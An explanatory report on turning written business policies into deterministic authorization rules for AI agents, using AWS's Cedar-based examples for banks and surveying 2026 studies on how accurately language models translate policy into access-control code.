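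An approver who checked all six pairs and found nothing wrong could still misjudge what the agent can do. None of the six rules permits the agent to verify an identity, request an approval, or file a dispute, so default deny blocks all three. Transfers require an identity check and refunds above $500 require an approval, so the six rules by themselves allow only refunds of up to $500 during business hours. The rest of the bank's document may well contain the missing permits. AWS's *Temporal policies*, part of the product documentation, warns policy authors to make sure that some rule permits any earlier step that another rule depends on.

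*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on 1 December that AWS had opened a preview of Greenlight, a new service for defining what agents may do. According to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), the service turns a customer's policies and procedures into deterministic rules and looks for gaps and conflicts among them.

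### How "only" gets lost

The bank's document allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00. The coded rule is a permit that matches during those hours. At 20:00 it doesn't match, so default deny blocks the refund unless another permit covers it.

Suppose the bank later adds a permit for refunding duplicate charges of up to $200 but forgets to limit it to business hours. At 20:00 the agent requests a $150 refund for a duplicate charge. The business-hours permit doesn't match, but the new one does, and no forbid applies, so the engine allows the refund. Refunds can now go out in the evening, even though the business-hours rule hasn't changed since the approver signed it.

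AWS's wording can give the impression that a single permit caps refunds. AWS describes a sample permit as allowing refunds "only when the amount is less than $500", but that limit holds only if no other permit allows larger refunds.

To make "only" hold whatever else is in the file, the bank needs a forbid as well. With the condition in words, it would be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
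unless { the time is between 9:00 and 17:00 };
```

No later permit can override this rule. The bank would still need its original permit for refunds during the day.

The transfer rule has the same weakness, though it sounds like a prohibition in English: do not start a transfer unless the caller has passed an identity check. Under AWS's convention, a sentence that grants something becomes a permit and a sentence that limits something becomes a forbid. This sentence could be read as either, and the tool wrote a permit. If the bank later permits all transfers below $100, those transfers will no longer need an identity check. The approval rule for refunds above $500 is a forbid, so it would still apply if the bank added a similar permit for refunds. The two sentences seem equally strict in English, but an approver who knows little Dogwood can tell the rules apart by the first word of each coded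 version.

Splitting a sentence can cause a similar problem. AWS says the business-hours sentence contains two obligations, one about the time and one about the amount. The finished code puts both in a single permit, so a refund must satisfy both. If the tool had written a separate permit for each, neither obligation would be enforced, even though each permit would be a fair translation of its half of the sentence. A $400 refund at midnight would match the permit about the amount. A $10,000 refund at noon would match the permit about the time, and would go out if a supervisor had approved the charge.

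### A private bank's seven controls

*Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another AWS example from the same month, describes a fictional private bank whose compliance team requires seven controls on an agent that trades for wealthy clients. The details here come from a copy that HKU SPACE, a school of the University of Hong Kong, republished on 7 August, and AWS may have corrected the original since. AWS doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the code, so the example is not evidence about the authoring tool.

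All seven controls became permits rather than forbids. Five of the permits cover the trading tool, and each has its own condition, such as a recent price or an advisor's approval. The compliance team wanted every condition to hold before a trade, but one matching permit is enough to allow it. Under the printed rules, a $200,000 trade that no advisor approved would go through if the agent had looked up a price in the previous 30 seconds.

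The post also says that a request proceeds if "all policies permit". A compliance officer who took this literally would think the seven rules worked as intended.

Several of the rules would be wrong even if the engine did require all of them:

| What compliance required | What the printed code does | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must have retrieved market prices within 1 minute of a trade | Requires a price from the last 30 seconds | A 45-second-old price satisfies the policy but not the code |
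| No more than $60,000 of trades in a session | Adds up a cost field in requests for prices, not in trades | Three trades of $30,000 add nothing to the total |
| The portfolio must be one that the client's profile lists | Compares the profile number in two requests and ignores the portfolio | A trade in another client's portfolio matches if the profile number is right |
| No trading after 15 minutes without contact with the advisor | Permits trading unless there was contact in the last 15 minutes | The permit matches after 20 minutes without contact, but not after 3 |

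The last rule does the opposite of what compliance asked because it begins with `permit` instead of `forbid`. "Unless" introduces an exception to whichever of these words begins the rule, so this rule takes permission away when there has been contact with the advisor. The policy called for a ban that such contact would lift.

Next to the code, AWS prints a table of the results the writer intended, not the output of a test. In the table, the engine allows a trade 3 minutes after contact and denies one 20 minutes after. This matches the written policy, so an approver who compared the table with the policy would see no problem. The change from 1 minute to 30 seconds is hard to spot because the explanation beside the code repeats it, as also happens with the error in AWS's "$500 or less" example.

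### Units, boundaries and unstated choices

The retail bank's code has no errors as plain as these. Its gaps come mostly from things that the written sentences leave open.

The number 2500 in the refund rule has no unit. AWS notes that the policy's "$2,500" and the tool's `amount` must agree, but the schema describes the amount only as a whole number. If the refund software counts in cents, 2500 means $25. The approval rule would then apply to anything above $5, and the $50,000 cap on transfers would become $500. The bank would soon notice, because nearly every refund would fail. The opposite mistake is worse, because no customer will complain about a limit that is too high. If an engineer writes 250000 believing the tool counts cents when it counts dollars, the limit becomes $250,000.

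A real refund tool might well count in cents, since it would have to refund charges such as $12.99. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, but AWS's *Limitations* lists a decimal type with up to four decimal places as the alternative. An approver can ask what unit each number in the rules is in without understanding these details.

Numerical limits cause smaller errors. The bank's policy allows three refund attempts in an hour, and the code blocks an attempt if the count is more than three. The count includes the current attempt, so the engine blocks the fourth. If the condition were "at least three", the engine would block the third. A reader who assumed that the count covered only earlier attempts would expect the engine to allow four under the current rule.

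AWS's own examples of a cap differ in the same way. The retail bank's rule blocks a transfer if the total is more than 50,000, so two transfers of $25,000 both pass. A sample rule in *Authoring temporal policies*, another part of AWS's documentation, blocks a transfer when the total reaches 3,000, so the third of three $1,000 transfers fails. A bank may want either rule, and the word "cap" fits both.

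A limit over the past 24 hours is different from a limit per calendar day, which resets at midnight. If a customer transfers $40,000 at 23:00 on Monday and another $40,000 at 1:00 on Tuesday, a $50,000 limit over the past 24 hours blocks the second transfer, while a $50,000 limit per calendar day allows both. AWS advises rule authors to specify if a limit should reset at midnight, because that needs a different control.

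A limit also has to specify what it applies to. AWS points out that "No more than three transfers per hour" doesn't specify whether the limit is per caller or per account. The bank's refund rule counts attempts per account, so a caller with two accounts could get six refunds in an hour, three on each. A per-caller limit would allow only three in total.

The bank's written transfer cap doesn't specify whether it applies to each account or to all accounts together, so the tool had to choose. The code adds up every transfer in the session, whichever account the money came from. If a customer moves $30,000 out of savings and then $30,000 out of a current account, the total reaches $60,000 and the engine blocks the second transfer. A cap per account would allow both. An approver who compared the written rule with the code would find them consistent and wouldn't learn that the tool had made a choice.

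These counts and totals each cover a single session, so they don't limit what a customer or an agent can do across several sessions.

The bank's policy tells staff to reject any dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. A simple comparison cannot recognize such a number in free text, so the coded rule calls a detector that returns a confidence score, and blocks the filing if the score is 0.2 or more. That threshold does not appear in the bank's document. AWS says 0.2 is the default for this check when the document gives no threshold.

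A threshold this low will probably catch most real Social Security numbers, but also some account or reference numbers that resemble them, and customers couldn't file complaints containing those numbers through the agent. A threshold of 0.8 would block fewer legitimate disputes but miss more real Social Security numbers. Choosing between these is a compliance decision, but this rule uses the software's default. The rule also checks only the description field. If the dispute form later gains a field for attachments or notes, the engine won't check it until somebody changes the rule.

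### Whether a refused call counts

The bank caps the amount "transferred" in the past 12 hours. Dogwood's history contains three kinds of event for tool calls: a request, a response if the tool succeeds, and an error. The coded cap adds up the amounts in the requests. AWS acknowledges in its post that the bank's wording leaves unclear whether a blocked or failed attempt counts. It explains that the tool uses requests because they include every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap.

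AWS describes requests differently in its documentation. It says that the engine records a request event "for each authorized request", and an error event when it denies a request or the tool fails. This most naturally means that a denied call produces no request event. The phrase could also mean every request submitted to the engine for authorization, in which case a denied call would produce both a request event and an error event, and the documentation would agree with the post.

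The difference matters once the engine blocks a large transfer. Suppose the agent asks to move $60,000 at 10:00 and $10 at 11:00 in the same session.

| Transfer | If denied calls count | If denied calls don't count |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 at 10:00 | Total $60,000, deny | Total $60,000, deny |
| $10 at 11:00 | Total $60,010, deny | Total $10, allow |

If the post's description is right, one mistyped amount would stop the customer from moving any money until 22:00 or until a new session begins. The documentation, read naturally, implies that the mistake has no further effect.

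The bank's two limits call for different readings. A refused transfer moves no money, so leaving it out fits the wording of the cap better. But the refund limit is explicitly on attempts. Suppose the agent tries three times to refund $800 without an approval, and the engine refuses each time. The supervisor then approves the charge, and the agent tries a fourth time. The engine blocks this attempt, as the written rule requires, only if denied calls count. Otherwise it allows the attempt, no matter how many it refused before.

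An approver can't tell from reading the rule whether a $10 transfer would go through an hour after the engine refuses a $60,000 one, because the code is the same either way. They would have to ask the engineer, who should run the two calls and show the result, since the published descriptions are unclear on this point.

The two descriptions agree on calls that the engine allows but the tool can't complete. Under both, these calls count toward the total. If the payment system is down when the agent tries to move $40,000, the engine still adds that amount. When the agent tries again, the total reaches $80,000 and the engine blocks the transfer, although no money has moved.

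Adding up only the successful transfers is closer to what "transferred" means, but it fails when an agent makes several calls at once. In an AWS example retold by InfoQ, an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 together under a $5,000 cap. None has succeeded when the engine checks them, so the total is zero each time and all $6,000 goes out. A rule that adds up requests denies the third transfer. In the code, the two versions differ by a single word, `request` or `response`.

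Adding up only successful transfers can also fail when calls come one at a time. The call that the engine is deciding on has no response yet, so its amount isn't in the total. A customer who had already moved $49,000 under the bank's cap could move another $30,000, because the total would still be $49,000. Such a rule would not enforce the bank's sentence, which blocks a transfer that "would exceed" the limit. Adding up requests, as the tool does, is therefore defensible, even though it sometimes blocks transfers that the sentence allows.

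Another, smaller difference is that the documentation requires every condition about the past to name the gateway the earlier call went through. The retail bank's rules, as printed in the post, leave this out, so an engineer who copied them would have to add it. The approver should therefore sign the version in the engine, not the one in a slide or proposal.

### Rules that Cedar ignores

A coded rule can match the written rule perfectly and still have no effect on some requests, because Cedar skips any rule it can't evaluate. The same is true of the bank's rules, because Dogwood leaves the final decision to Cedar.

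A missing value can make Cedar ignore a rule as easily as a misspelled field name can. The bank's list of tools shows no optional inputs, but AWS's documentation includes a tool that has some. Suppose the refund amount were optional, and leaving it out meant refunding the whole charge. If the agent asked to refund a $1,900 charge without giving an amount, the rule forbidding refunds above $500 would have no amount to check, so Cedar would ignore it.

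In the bank's example, the permit for refunds up to $2,500 also needs the amount, so Cedar would ignore both rules and still deny the refund by default. But if the bank had another permit that didn't mention the amount, such as one for any charge in an open dispute, that permit would match and the $1,900 refund would go out without a supervisor's approval.

Validating rules against the tool schema also greatly reduces this risk, because Cedar's validator rejects a rule that uses an optional field without first checking that the field is there. The engineer must then decide what happens when the amount is missing, and can write a forbid rule that blocks the refund if the amount is missing or above 500. Compliance should hear about this decision because it is a policy choice.

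The authoring tool validates every rule it produces, and AWS describes a similar check in its tool for writing Cedar. Rules that an engineer writes or edits by hand need the same check. AWS's sample command for adding a rule includes a setting called `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`. Judging by its name, it rejects a rule if the validator finds any problem. An approver can ask whether the bank uses that setting.

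A rule can also become invalid after approval. If an engineer renames `amount` to `refund_amount` in the refund software, the old rules refer to a field that no longer exists. InfoQ lists consistent field and action names among the conditions for relying on Dogwood. The bank should validate its rules again whenever the tools change, even if the rules haven't.

Validation won't catch a rule that uses the wrong field if that field exists. For example, the coded version of the private bank's $60,000 limit adds up a cost from price requests instead of trades. The validator will reject this rule if the price tool has no cost field, but if the field exists, the rule will pass even though it never counts a trade.

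### The rules that the tool sets aside

The authoring tool returns two lists. One contains the coded rules, each with the sentence behind it, and the other contains the sentences that the tool didn't translate. AWS gives an example of each of the four usual reasons:

| Written rule | Why the engine can't enforce it | Where the rule could go |
|---|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest and use sound professional judgment | It names no action or value to check | The agent's instructions, training and evaluations |
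| Redact Social Security numbers before storing a dispute | The engine can allow or block a call but can't change its contents | Separate software that edits the text |
| No wire transfers on weekends or US federal bank holidays | Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar | A similar rule that Dogwood can express, or another system |
| At most ten transfers per customer per day across all sessions | The engine's history covers one session | Another system that counts across sessions |

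For any such rule, AWS suggests that the organization rewrite it, move it to a different control, or accept that people will have to carry it out. One alternative control may be the gateway's rate limiting, which AWS released alongside Dogwood, according to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026). An approver could ask whether that would cover the limit across sessions.

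This second list matters as much as the coded rules because each sentence on it is still part of the bank's policy. If the tool sets aside the ban on holiday transfers, the ban still applies, but the engine won't enforce it. A permit for wire transfers that checks only the caller's identity will match on 25 December too. If the approver sees and signs only the coded rules, people may conclude from the signature that the engine enforces the ban, even if every coded rule is correct.

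Compliance staff are also better able to judge the list than any other part of the output. It is in ordinary language, and they need to know the bank, not Dogwood, to decide whether a person or another system can take over a rule. For each entry, the approver can ask who will enforce the rule and refuse to sign until a person or system is named.

The tool splits the document into short sentences before translating it, and returns each coded rule with its short sentence, which may differ from the sentence in the original document. If an exception is lost in the split, the short sentence and the code will match, but both will be wrong. An approver can guard against this by numbering the obligations in the original document and looking for any that are missing from both lists.

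Some gaps appear on neither list because the document doesn't cover them. The bank defines business hours as 9:00 to 17:00 but doesn't specify days of the week. Human staff would probably assume this means Monday to Friday, but the engine will allow a refund at noon on a Sunday. Adding "on weekdays" to the sentence would move that part to the list of rules the tool sets aside, because Dogwood can't determine the day of the week.

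## How accurately language models turn written policy into rules

Researchers have long tried to measure how often mistakes like those in AWS's examples occur. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023) reviewed 49 publications on tools for writing access rules and concluded that automatic generators weren't reliable unless a human expert checked the output. Language models have improved a great deal since then. Several teams tested them in 2026, and the results range from 15% to more than 99% correct, partly because the teams defined "correct" differently.

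### Valid code and correct code

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a written requirement and a schema for each of 375 scenarios, and asked for a Cedar policy in one attempt. Over 97% of the policies were valid, meaning Cedar accepted the code, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's were correct.

A policy counted as correct if it passed all of its automated checks. Some checks set the most access the policy could grant, and others set the least it had to grant. Claude Opus 5 passed about 73% of the individual checks, which means many of the policies counted as wrong still passed most of their checks.

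One requirement in the data sets two conditions for payments by finance managers. The payment must fall within business hours, and the invoice must already be approved, although a manager on the corporate network can skip the approval. The exception concerns the approval of invoices, not the hours. A natural-looking policy would put it in a rule of its own. With the conditions in words:

```
permit when { business hours AND approved invoice };
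permit when { corporate network };
```

Under these rules, a manager in the office can issue a payment at midnight. The correct version is a single permit that requires business hours and either an approved invoice or the corporate network. Zhou and colleagues warn that such mistakes are hard to spot by reading the policy.

AWS's authoring tool tries again when the compiler rejects a rule, which helps only with invalid code. In this test, nearly all the code was valid, and most of the mistakes were in its meaning. However, the models had only brief instructions and one attempt, and newer versions have come out since. Training helped somewhat. A much smaller open model reached 46.9% after the team trained it on about 5,400 verified scenarios.

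### A template, a compiler and a back-translation

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, describe a system, NGAC-IR, that gives the language model a smaller job. It produces rules for NGAC, the standard that represents permissions as a graph, in three steps:

1. **Template.** For each sentence, the model fills in a fixed form: who may, must or must not do what, to which resource, and under which condition. The software prevents the model from writing anything that doesn't fit the form.
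2. **Compiler.** An ordinary program with fixed rules turns the forms into a graph. Every rule keeps the number of the sentence it came from.
3. **Back-translation.** The system writes each finished rule out again as an English sentence. A language model, in a separate call, then judges whether the source sentence states that rule. If it doesn't, the system flags the rule for a person to review.

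The team ran NGAC-IR on 714 sentences from public requirements documents for a hospital record system, a university's course registration and a conference management system. The compiler couldn't process 32 of the resulting forms without the restriction in the first step. Adding the restriction let it process them all, but the rules matched the reference answers about as often as before (44.5% against 44.1%).

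The back-translation is meant to address a weakness in an earlier system from the same group. In *Text2NGAC*, Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked finished graphs with structural tests, such as whether every sentence appears in the graph and whether any rule both allows and denies the same access. They then planted errors to evaluate the tests. The tests caught 99.7% of 918 errors, but the team had designed most of these around what the tests check. When the team changed 120 permissions to name a broader resource than the sentence did, the tests caught only 11 (9.2%). For example, a rule might give access to a patient's whole record when the sentence mentions only the patient's identification number. The graph is still well formed, so it passes the structural tests.

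NGAC-IR's back-translation caught 109 of the same 120 errors (90.8%). It would render the rule as something like "staff may view the patient record", and the judging model would flag the mismatch because the policy sentence mentions only the number.

An approver could use this method without reading code, since both sentences are in English. It works only if the back-translation comes from the code and the approver compares it with the original policy, as AWS's "$500 or less" example showed.

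### Matching an annotator and matching the sentence

Habib and colleagues compared NGAC-IR's rules with those an annotator wrote for the same sentence, counting any difference as an error. They also checked whether the rules were faithful to the sentence itself. The rules matched the annotator's exactly for only 30% to 64% of sentences, depending on the document, but were faithful for 95.7% of all 714 sentences.

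Many of the differences between the annotator's rules and the model's are harmless. The annotator may write `appointment_detail` where the model writes `appointment_details`. "The system displays the list" can be read as a statement about what the system contains or as a duty to show the list. A second annotator who went through the same sentences sometimes disagreed with the first even on the type of rule.

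Exact match can also make a system look better than it is, as Text2NGAC's scores show:

| Document | NGAC-IR, exact match | NGAC-IR, faithful | Text2NGAC, exact match | Text2NGAC, faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, shorter set (234 sentences) | 53.0% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Hospital records, longer set (351) | 37.0% | 93.4% | 99.1% | 84.9% |
| Course registration (75) | 64.0% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 100% |
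| Conference management (54) | 29.6% | 100% | 98.1% | 83.3% |

The Text2NGAC team wrote both the system and the reference rules used to score it, and its instructions to the models follow the same conventions as those rules. On the longer hospital set, Text2NGAC matched the reference for all but about three sentences, but the later study found its rules unfaithful to about 53. If both studies scored the same output, about 50 of the reference rules were wrong by the later study's standard. A buyer who sees a claim of "99% accurate" should ask who wrote the reference rules.

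Faithfulness is the more useful measure for an approver, but the team defined it generously. An output still counts as faithful if it has a "minor problem", such as naming a resource too generally. The 120 planted errors were the same kind of mistake, and in a permission it can allow more than the policy intended. The share of sentences without any problem was 77.0%.

The authors also marked the outputs themselves, with help from a language model. They didn't know which system had produced each output, so the comparison between systems is probably fair, but another team might have disagreed about which problems were minor and which were errors.

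### What the flags leave behind

The back-translation check, together with a few simple word searches, flagged 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%). The results work out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Minor problem | 24 | 109 | 133 |
| Correct | 25 | 525 | 550 |
| Total | 75 | 639 | 714 |

About one flag in three is a real error. A reviewer who judges all 75 flags correctly will still miss five errors among the 639 unflagged sentences. If the reviewer also checks 50 of those sentences at random, the chance of finding any of the five errors is about one in three. If the same rates held for a bank with 200 written rules, the reviewer would see about 21 flags, 7 of them real errors, and would miss one or two errors among the unflagged rules.

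Three of the five errors the check missed are rules that lost a condition, and a permission without its condition allows too much. NGAC-IR dropped a condition in only four sentences, so the check caught just one of them.

The most common error, accounting for 18 of the 31, was recording a permission or duty only as a statement that one thing belongs to another, which left no rule to translate back. The system caught 17 of these, mostly through the word searches, which look for "may", "must" or "is presented with" in sentences that produced no rule. It caught 9 of the other 13 errors (69%), well below its 94.6% on 650 planted errors, perhaps because the planted errors were more obvious. In most of them, the team had swapped in a name that shared no word with the original, whereas the real errors the system missed stayed close to the wording of the sentence.

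The system used the same language model to write the rules and to judge them, so the model might miss its own mistakes. A judge from another model family caught 24 errors, compared with 26 for the original judge. Together the two missed only four, so adding a second judge helps a little.

Nobody tested whether a reviewer shown a flagged rule makes the right decision. Each flag comes with a one-line reason, which should help. For 81% of the planted errors that the judge caught, the reason identified both the wrong resource and the right one. But a reviewer who finds that two in three flags are false alarms may start approving flagged rules without checking them carefully. If that reviewer missed one in five of the flagged errors, about ten errors would remain instead of five. The reviewer could also wrongly change the rules for some of the 25 flagged sentences that had correct ones.

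### Conditions that survive only as comments

To enforce its rules, NGAC-IR exports them to the Policy Machine, NIST's reference software for NGAC. The export language has no way to express a condition, so the system writes each condition as a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer ignores. In Cedar, the same problem would look like this:

```
// only if a supervisor approved this charge
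permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource);
```

An approver would see the supervisor's approval in the file and reasonably assume that the engine requires it, but the engine would allow every refund. In NGAC-IR's ordinary export, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) were broader than the written policy for this reason.

The export still gave the expected answer to all 390 requests in its enforcement test on the Policy Machine, but the team had worked out those answers from the compiled rules, not the original sentences. The team then made a stricter export that leaves out all conditional permissions and lists them for other software to check. It also scored 390 out of 390, although it denied 23 requests that the ordinary export had allowed.

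Habib and colleagues recommend the strict export for real use. It blocks legitimate work until someone builds the missing checks, but people will notice when their work is blocked. Approvers who receive a file with English comments should ask an engineer which lines the engine ignores, or ask for a copy without the comments.

### Approving one small statement at a time

With NGAC-IR, people review rules after the system has written them, whereas the system in *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) prompts for approval before it writes any policy.

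AutoCedar first splits the policy document into sentences. A language model proposes the vocabulary the rules will need, such as "each track has an album", and a reviewer accepts or rejects each item. The model then proposes which actions each sentence applies to. If the document doesn't make clear whether it permits only the cases it lists, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide. Finally, the model turns each requirement into a short Cedar condition, and the reviewer sees it in plain English next to its source sentence.

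AutoCedar uses the approved pieces to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and which it must block. A language model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against these requirements and sends any mismatch back to the model until the policy meets them.

The team's running example is a musician who shares an album through a web app under the rule "Band members may download any track". The correct encoding checks whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. An encoding that instead gives each user a role and checks whether it is "band member" lets a member of any band in the system download the album.

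If the reviewer approves the wrong version, AutoCedar builds it into the target, so the policy matches the target and passes every later check. Translating the rule back into English might not reveal the mistake, because the result would probably be "a band member may download the track", which reads just like the original. A bank could make the same mistake with "the account manager may approve a refund" when only the manager of that customer's account should be allowed to. An approver is more likely to catch it by asking about a specific case, such as whether another customer's account manager could approve this refund.

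Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy. Using GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar produced a policy that allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 89.0% of cases. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policy directly, it scored 66.0%. This second score is about twice GPT-6 Astra's in *RAISE*, but the test cases and scoring differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

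AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases, and all 197 policies agreed with their targets and passed every check. Nineteen of them, nearly one in ten, were still wrong because their targets were wrong. In 17 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference policy blocks.

The experiment left out the step where the band-member mistake happens, because both methods received the correct vocabulary in advance. The team covered that step in a separate test on requirements documents like those used for NGAC-IR. Each method had to invent its own vocabulary, and the team then put 316 access requests to the resulting policies:

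| Document | Requests | Decided correctly by AutoCedar's policy | Decided correctly by the directly written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 58 | 42 |
| Conference management | 41 | 31 | 16 |
| Hospital records | 208 | 179 | 51 |
| All | 316 | 268 | 109 |

Nearly all of AutoCedar's failures were on requests that its vocabulary couldn't express. It got only two of the 270 requests it could express wrong. The direct method did badly on hospital records because its vocabulary was too general. It could express 189 of the hospital requests but lacked the distinctions needed to decide them correctly.

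No human approver took part in any of this. A reviewer in AutoCedar can be a person or a language model, but the team states that it hasn't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers. It did ask 14 people to choose whether a Cedar excerpt from AutoCedar or one from direct generation handled a given request better, and they chose AutoCedar in 82 of 98 answers. Picking the better of two policies is easier, though, than deciding whether one small statement is right with nothing to compare it with.

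### Tests that repeat the rule's mistakes

In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Apple engineers Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe a tool that tests the rules it generates, to try to make them more reliable. The tool breaks each sentence into parts, such as who is acting, what action they are taking and under which condition, and turns the parts into Rego. It then uses the same parts to write positive tests, which are requests the rule should allow, and negative tests, which are requests it should block.

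In a test on 485 access statements from a public dataset, the tool set aside 96 as unclear and produced working code for 371 of the remaining 389. Of these 371, 82.2% passed their positive tests and 98.9% passed their negative tests.

Default deny makes the negative tests easy to pass, and the positive tests don't catch rules that allow too much. Suppose the policy lets nurses view the records of patients on their own ward, but the tool drops "on their own ward" when it breaks up the sentence. The resulting rule lets any nurse view any record. The positive test uses a nurse and the negative test might use a receptionist, so the rule passes both. Someone who knows the policy would have thought to test a nurse from another ward, which would have exposed the error.

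The paper's reasons for using Rego include that it is readable enough for non-technical users to validate the output, but this wasn't tested with any users.

Their later study, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), compared an improved version of the tool with a single instruction to a language model, using 372 statements from the same dataset. The tool produced code that passed all the automated checks for 50.3% of the statements, against 15.3% for the single instruction. Most of the difference comes from statements where the single instruction produced no code. On the 77 statements where both methods produced code, the tool's code passed for 90.9% and the single instruction's for 74.0%. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a rule matches the intent of the policy, as the paper notes.

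The authors also describe four mistakes that language models make repeatedly and that a compiler won't catch. The examples of written rules here are simplified:

| Mistake | Written rule | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prohibition | Interns may not delete records | Nothing forbids it, so any rule that permits deletion will let interns delete too |
| Lost condition | Managers may view reports for their team | Managers may view every report |
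| Too many people | The assigned nurse may view the chart | Any nurse may view the chart |
| No default | Block whatever the policy doesn't allow | An unmatched request gets no answer, and other software may let it through |

The nurse rule has the same kind of error as the band-member rule, though a different team found it in a different language. Approvers could reasonably check for this error whenever a policy says "the" manager, "their" customer or "assigned" staff.

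The improved tool handles some of these cases with a simple search. If the original sentence contains a phrase such as "their own records" and the code has no condition about ownership, the tool sends the code back. All five rules of this kind were then translated correctly, compared with two under the single instruction. For prohibitions, the number correct rose from three of eight to seven. These samples are far too small to estimate a general error rate, but a compliance department could make a similar list of phrases from its own policies and check that each has a matching condition in the code.

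### Rules for an agent's tool calls

The test documents so far have described what people may do in a system. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) wrote rules for an AI agent that uses medical records, which is closer to the bank's situation. They started from an 88-rule policy that other researchers had written with a language model's help, coding 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had one model turn the policy into Cedar and a second judge whether the code matched the text. They also replayed recordings of the agent's work against the resulting code.

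On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even though the agent was already working under the 23 hand-coded rules. The paper counts these blocks as violations of the rest of the policy. That may be right, since two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before it changes anything, and the recorded agent may never have been told to do so. But the paper doesn't report how many of the blocks were mistaken or compare each Cedar rule with the policy sentence it came from, so the high block rate could mean that the rules cover the policy well or that they are too strict.

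### Leaving the rules in English

A firm could avoid translation by leaving the rules in ordinary language and having a model apply them, as Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) do in *Policy-as-Prompt*. In their system, one model extracts rules from an application's design documents. The system lists the rules in plain English, with examples of what to allow and what to block, and a security engineer approves the list. A second model then checks everything that enters or leaves the application against the list.

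The machine applies the same text that the approver reads, so no translation into code can go wrong. But enforcement is no longer deterministic, so an approver can understand a rule correctly and still not know how the machine will apply it.

Kholkar and Ahuja tested the system on a human resources application and a security operations application, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each. The best model, GPT-4o, decided correctly in 68% to 73% of cases, and the smallest model in 32% to 42%. The test included deliberate attacks, so everyday error rates might be lower. Kholkar and Ahuja don't say how many of the errors let through something that should have been blocked and how many blocked something legitimate, which is what a compliance officer would most want to know.

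The system also missed many rules. The best model found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified in the design documents for human resources, but only 19.4% in those for security operations. An approver would find the resulting list easy to read but might not notice that half of the rules were missing.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones would surely do better, but not all recent results are encouraging. In *ActPlane* (2026), a newer model that judged each tool call reached the right outcome in 48.4% of 190 deliberately difficult coding-agent runs, about the same as simple pattern matching. No policy engine can enforce a rule such as "act in the customer's best financial interest", so realistically a model or a person still has to judge it. A policy engine can enforce a $500 limit the same way every time, so there is little reason to use a model that might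 decide the same case differently another time.

### From hospital records to refunds

None of these studies used a real bank's policy, so their results may not carry over to one. Hospital and university documents mostly describe who may view or edit what, while the bank's rules depend on amounts, time limits and running totals. NGAC-IR's template has no place for quantities, so it couldn't record a $2,500 limit. *RAISE* includes finance scenarios with thresholds and business hours, but a language model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, and such text is usually clearer than what people write. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports that a model extracted rules from AI guidance and enterprise standards about as well as people did, but these were not rules for an agent's tool calls. None of the studies tested Dogwood, which has rules about past actions.

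Rewording a policy can also change how accurately a model translates it. Habib and colleagues reworded about 40 sentences from each of three documents without changing their meaning, and ran one model from Text2NGAC on both versions. The share of sentences it got right fell by 14 to 19 percentage points. With the full system, which they tried only on the conference document, the share fell by about 8 points, but the sample was too small to rule out no fall. A compliance officer who tidies up a policy's wording and regenerates the rules may get different ones. Switching to a newer version of the same vendor's model also lowered the exact-match score on the shorter hospital set, from 80.8% to 58.5%.

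A bank therefore can't rely on a published accuracy figure and would have to measure accuracy on its own policy. It could take a hundred sentences from the policy and generate rules from them. For each sentence, compliance staff would decide what should happen in a few specific cases before seeing what the engine does. The bank would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or reworded the policy.

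## What happens when people turn law into code

People who turn law into code make many of the same mistakes that language models made in those tests, so a bank may not avoid them by having people write its rules. Tax offices and benefits agencies have paid programmers to turn statutes into software for decades, and some of the results are on public record. Before the software can run, these programmers also have to settle questions that the law doesn't answer.

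### A speed limit and 52 programmers

Few laws look easier to automate than a speed limit. Speeding is a strict liability offence, so drivers are liable whatever their reasons, and in principle a program only has to compare a car's speed with the limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper that Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) lists among the talks at a Stanford meeting that April. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the researchers asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, and a sensor recorded one car's speed over an hour-long commute.

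According to a first-person account in Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers had to decide whether every reading above the speed limit was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run of them was a single one. Police officers do not face this choice. The programmers also had to decide whether speeding for longer made the offence worse.

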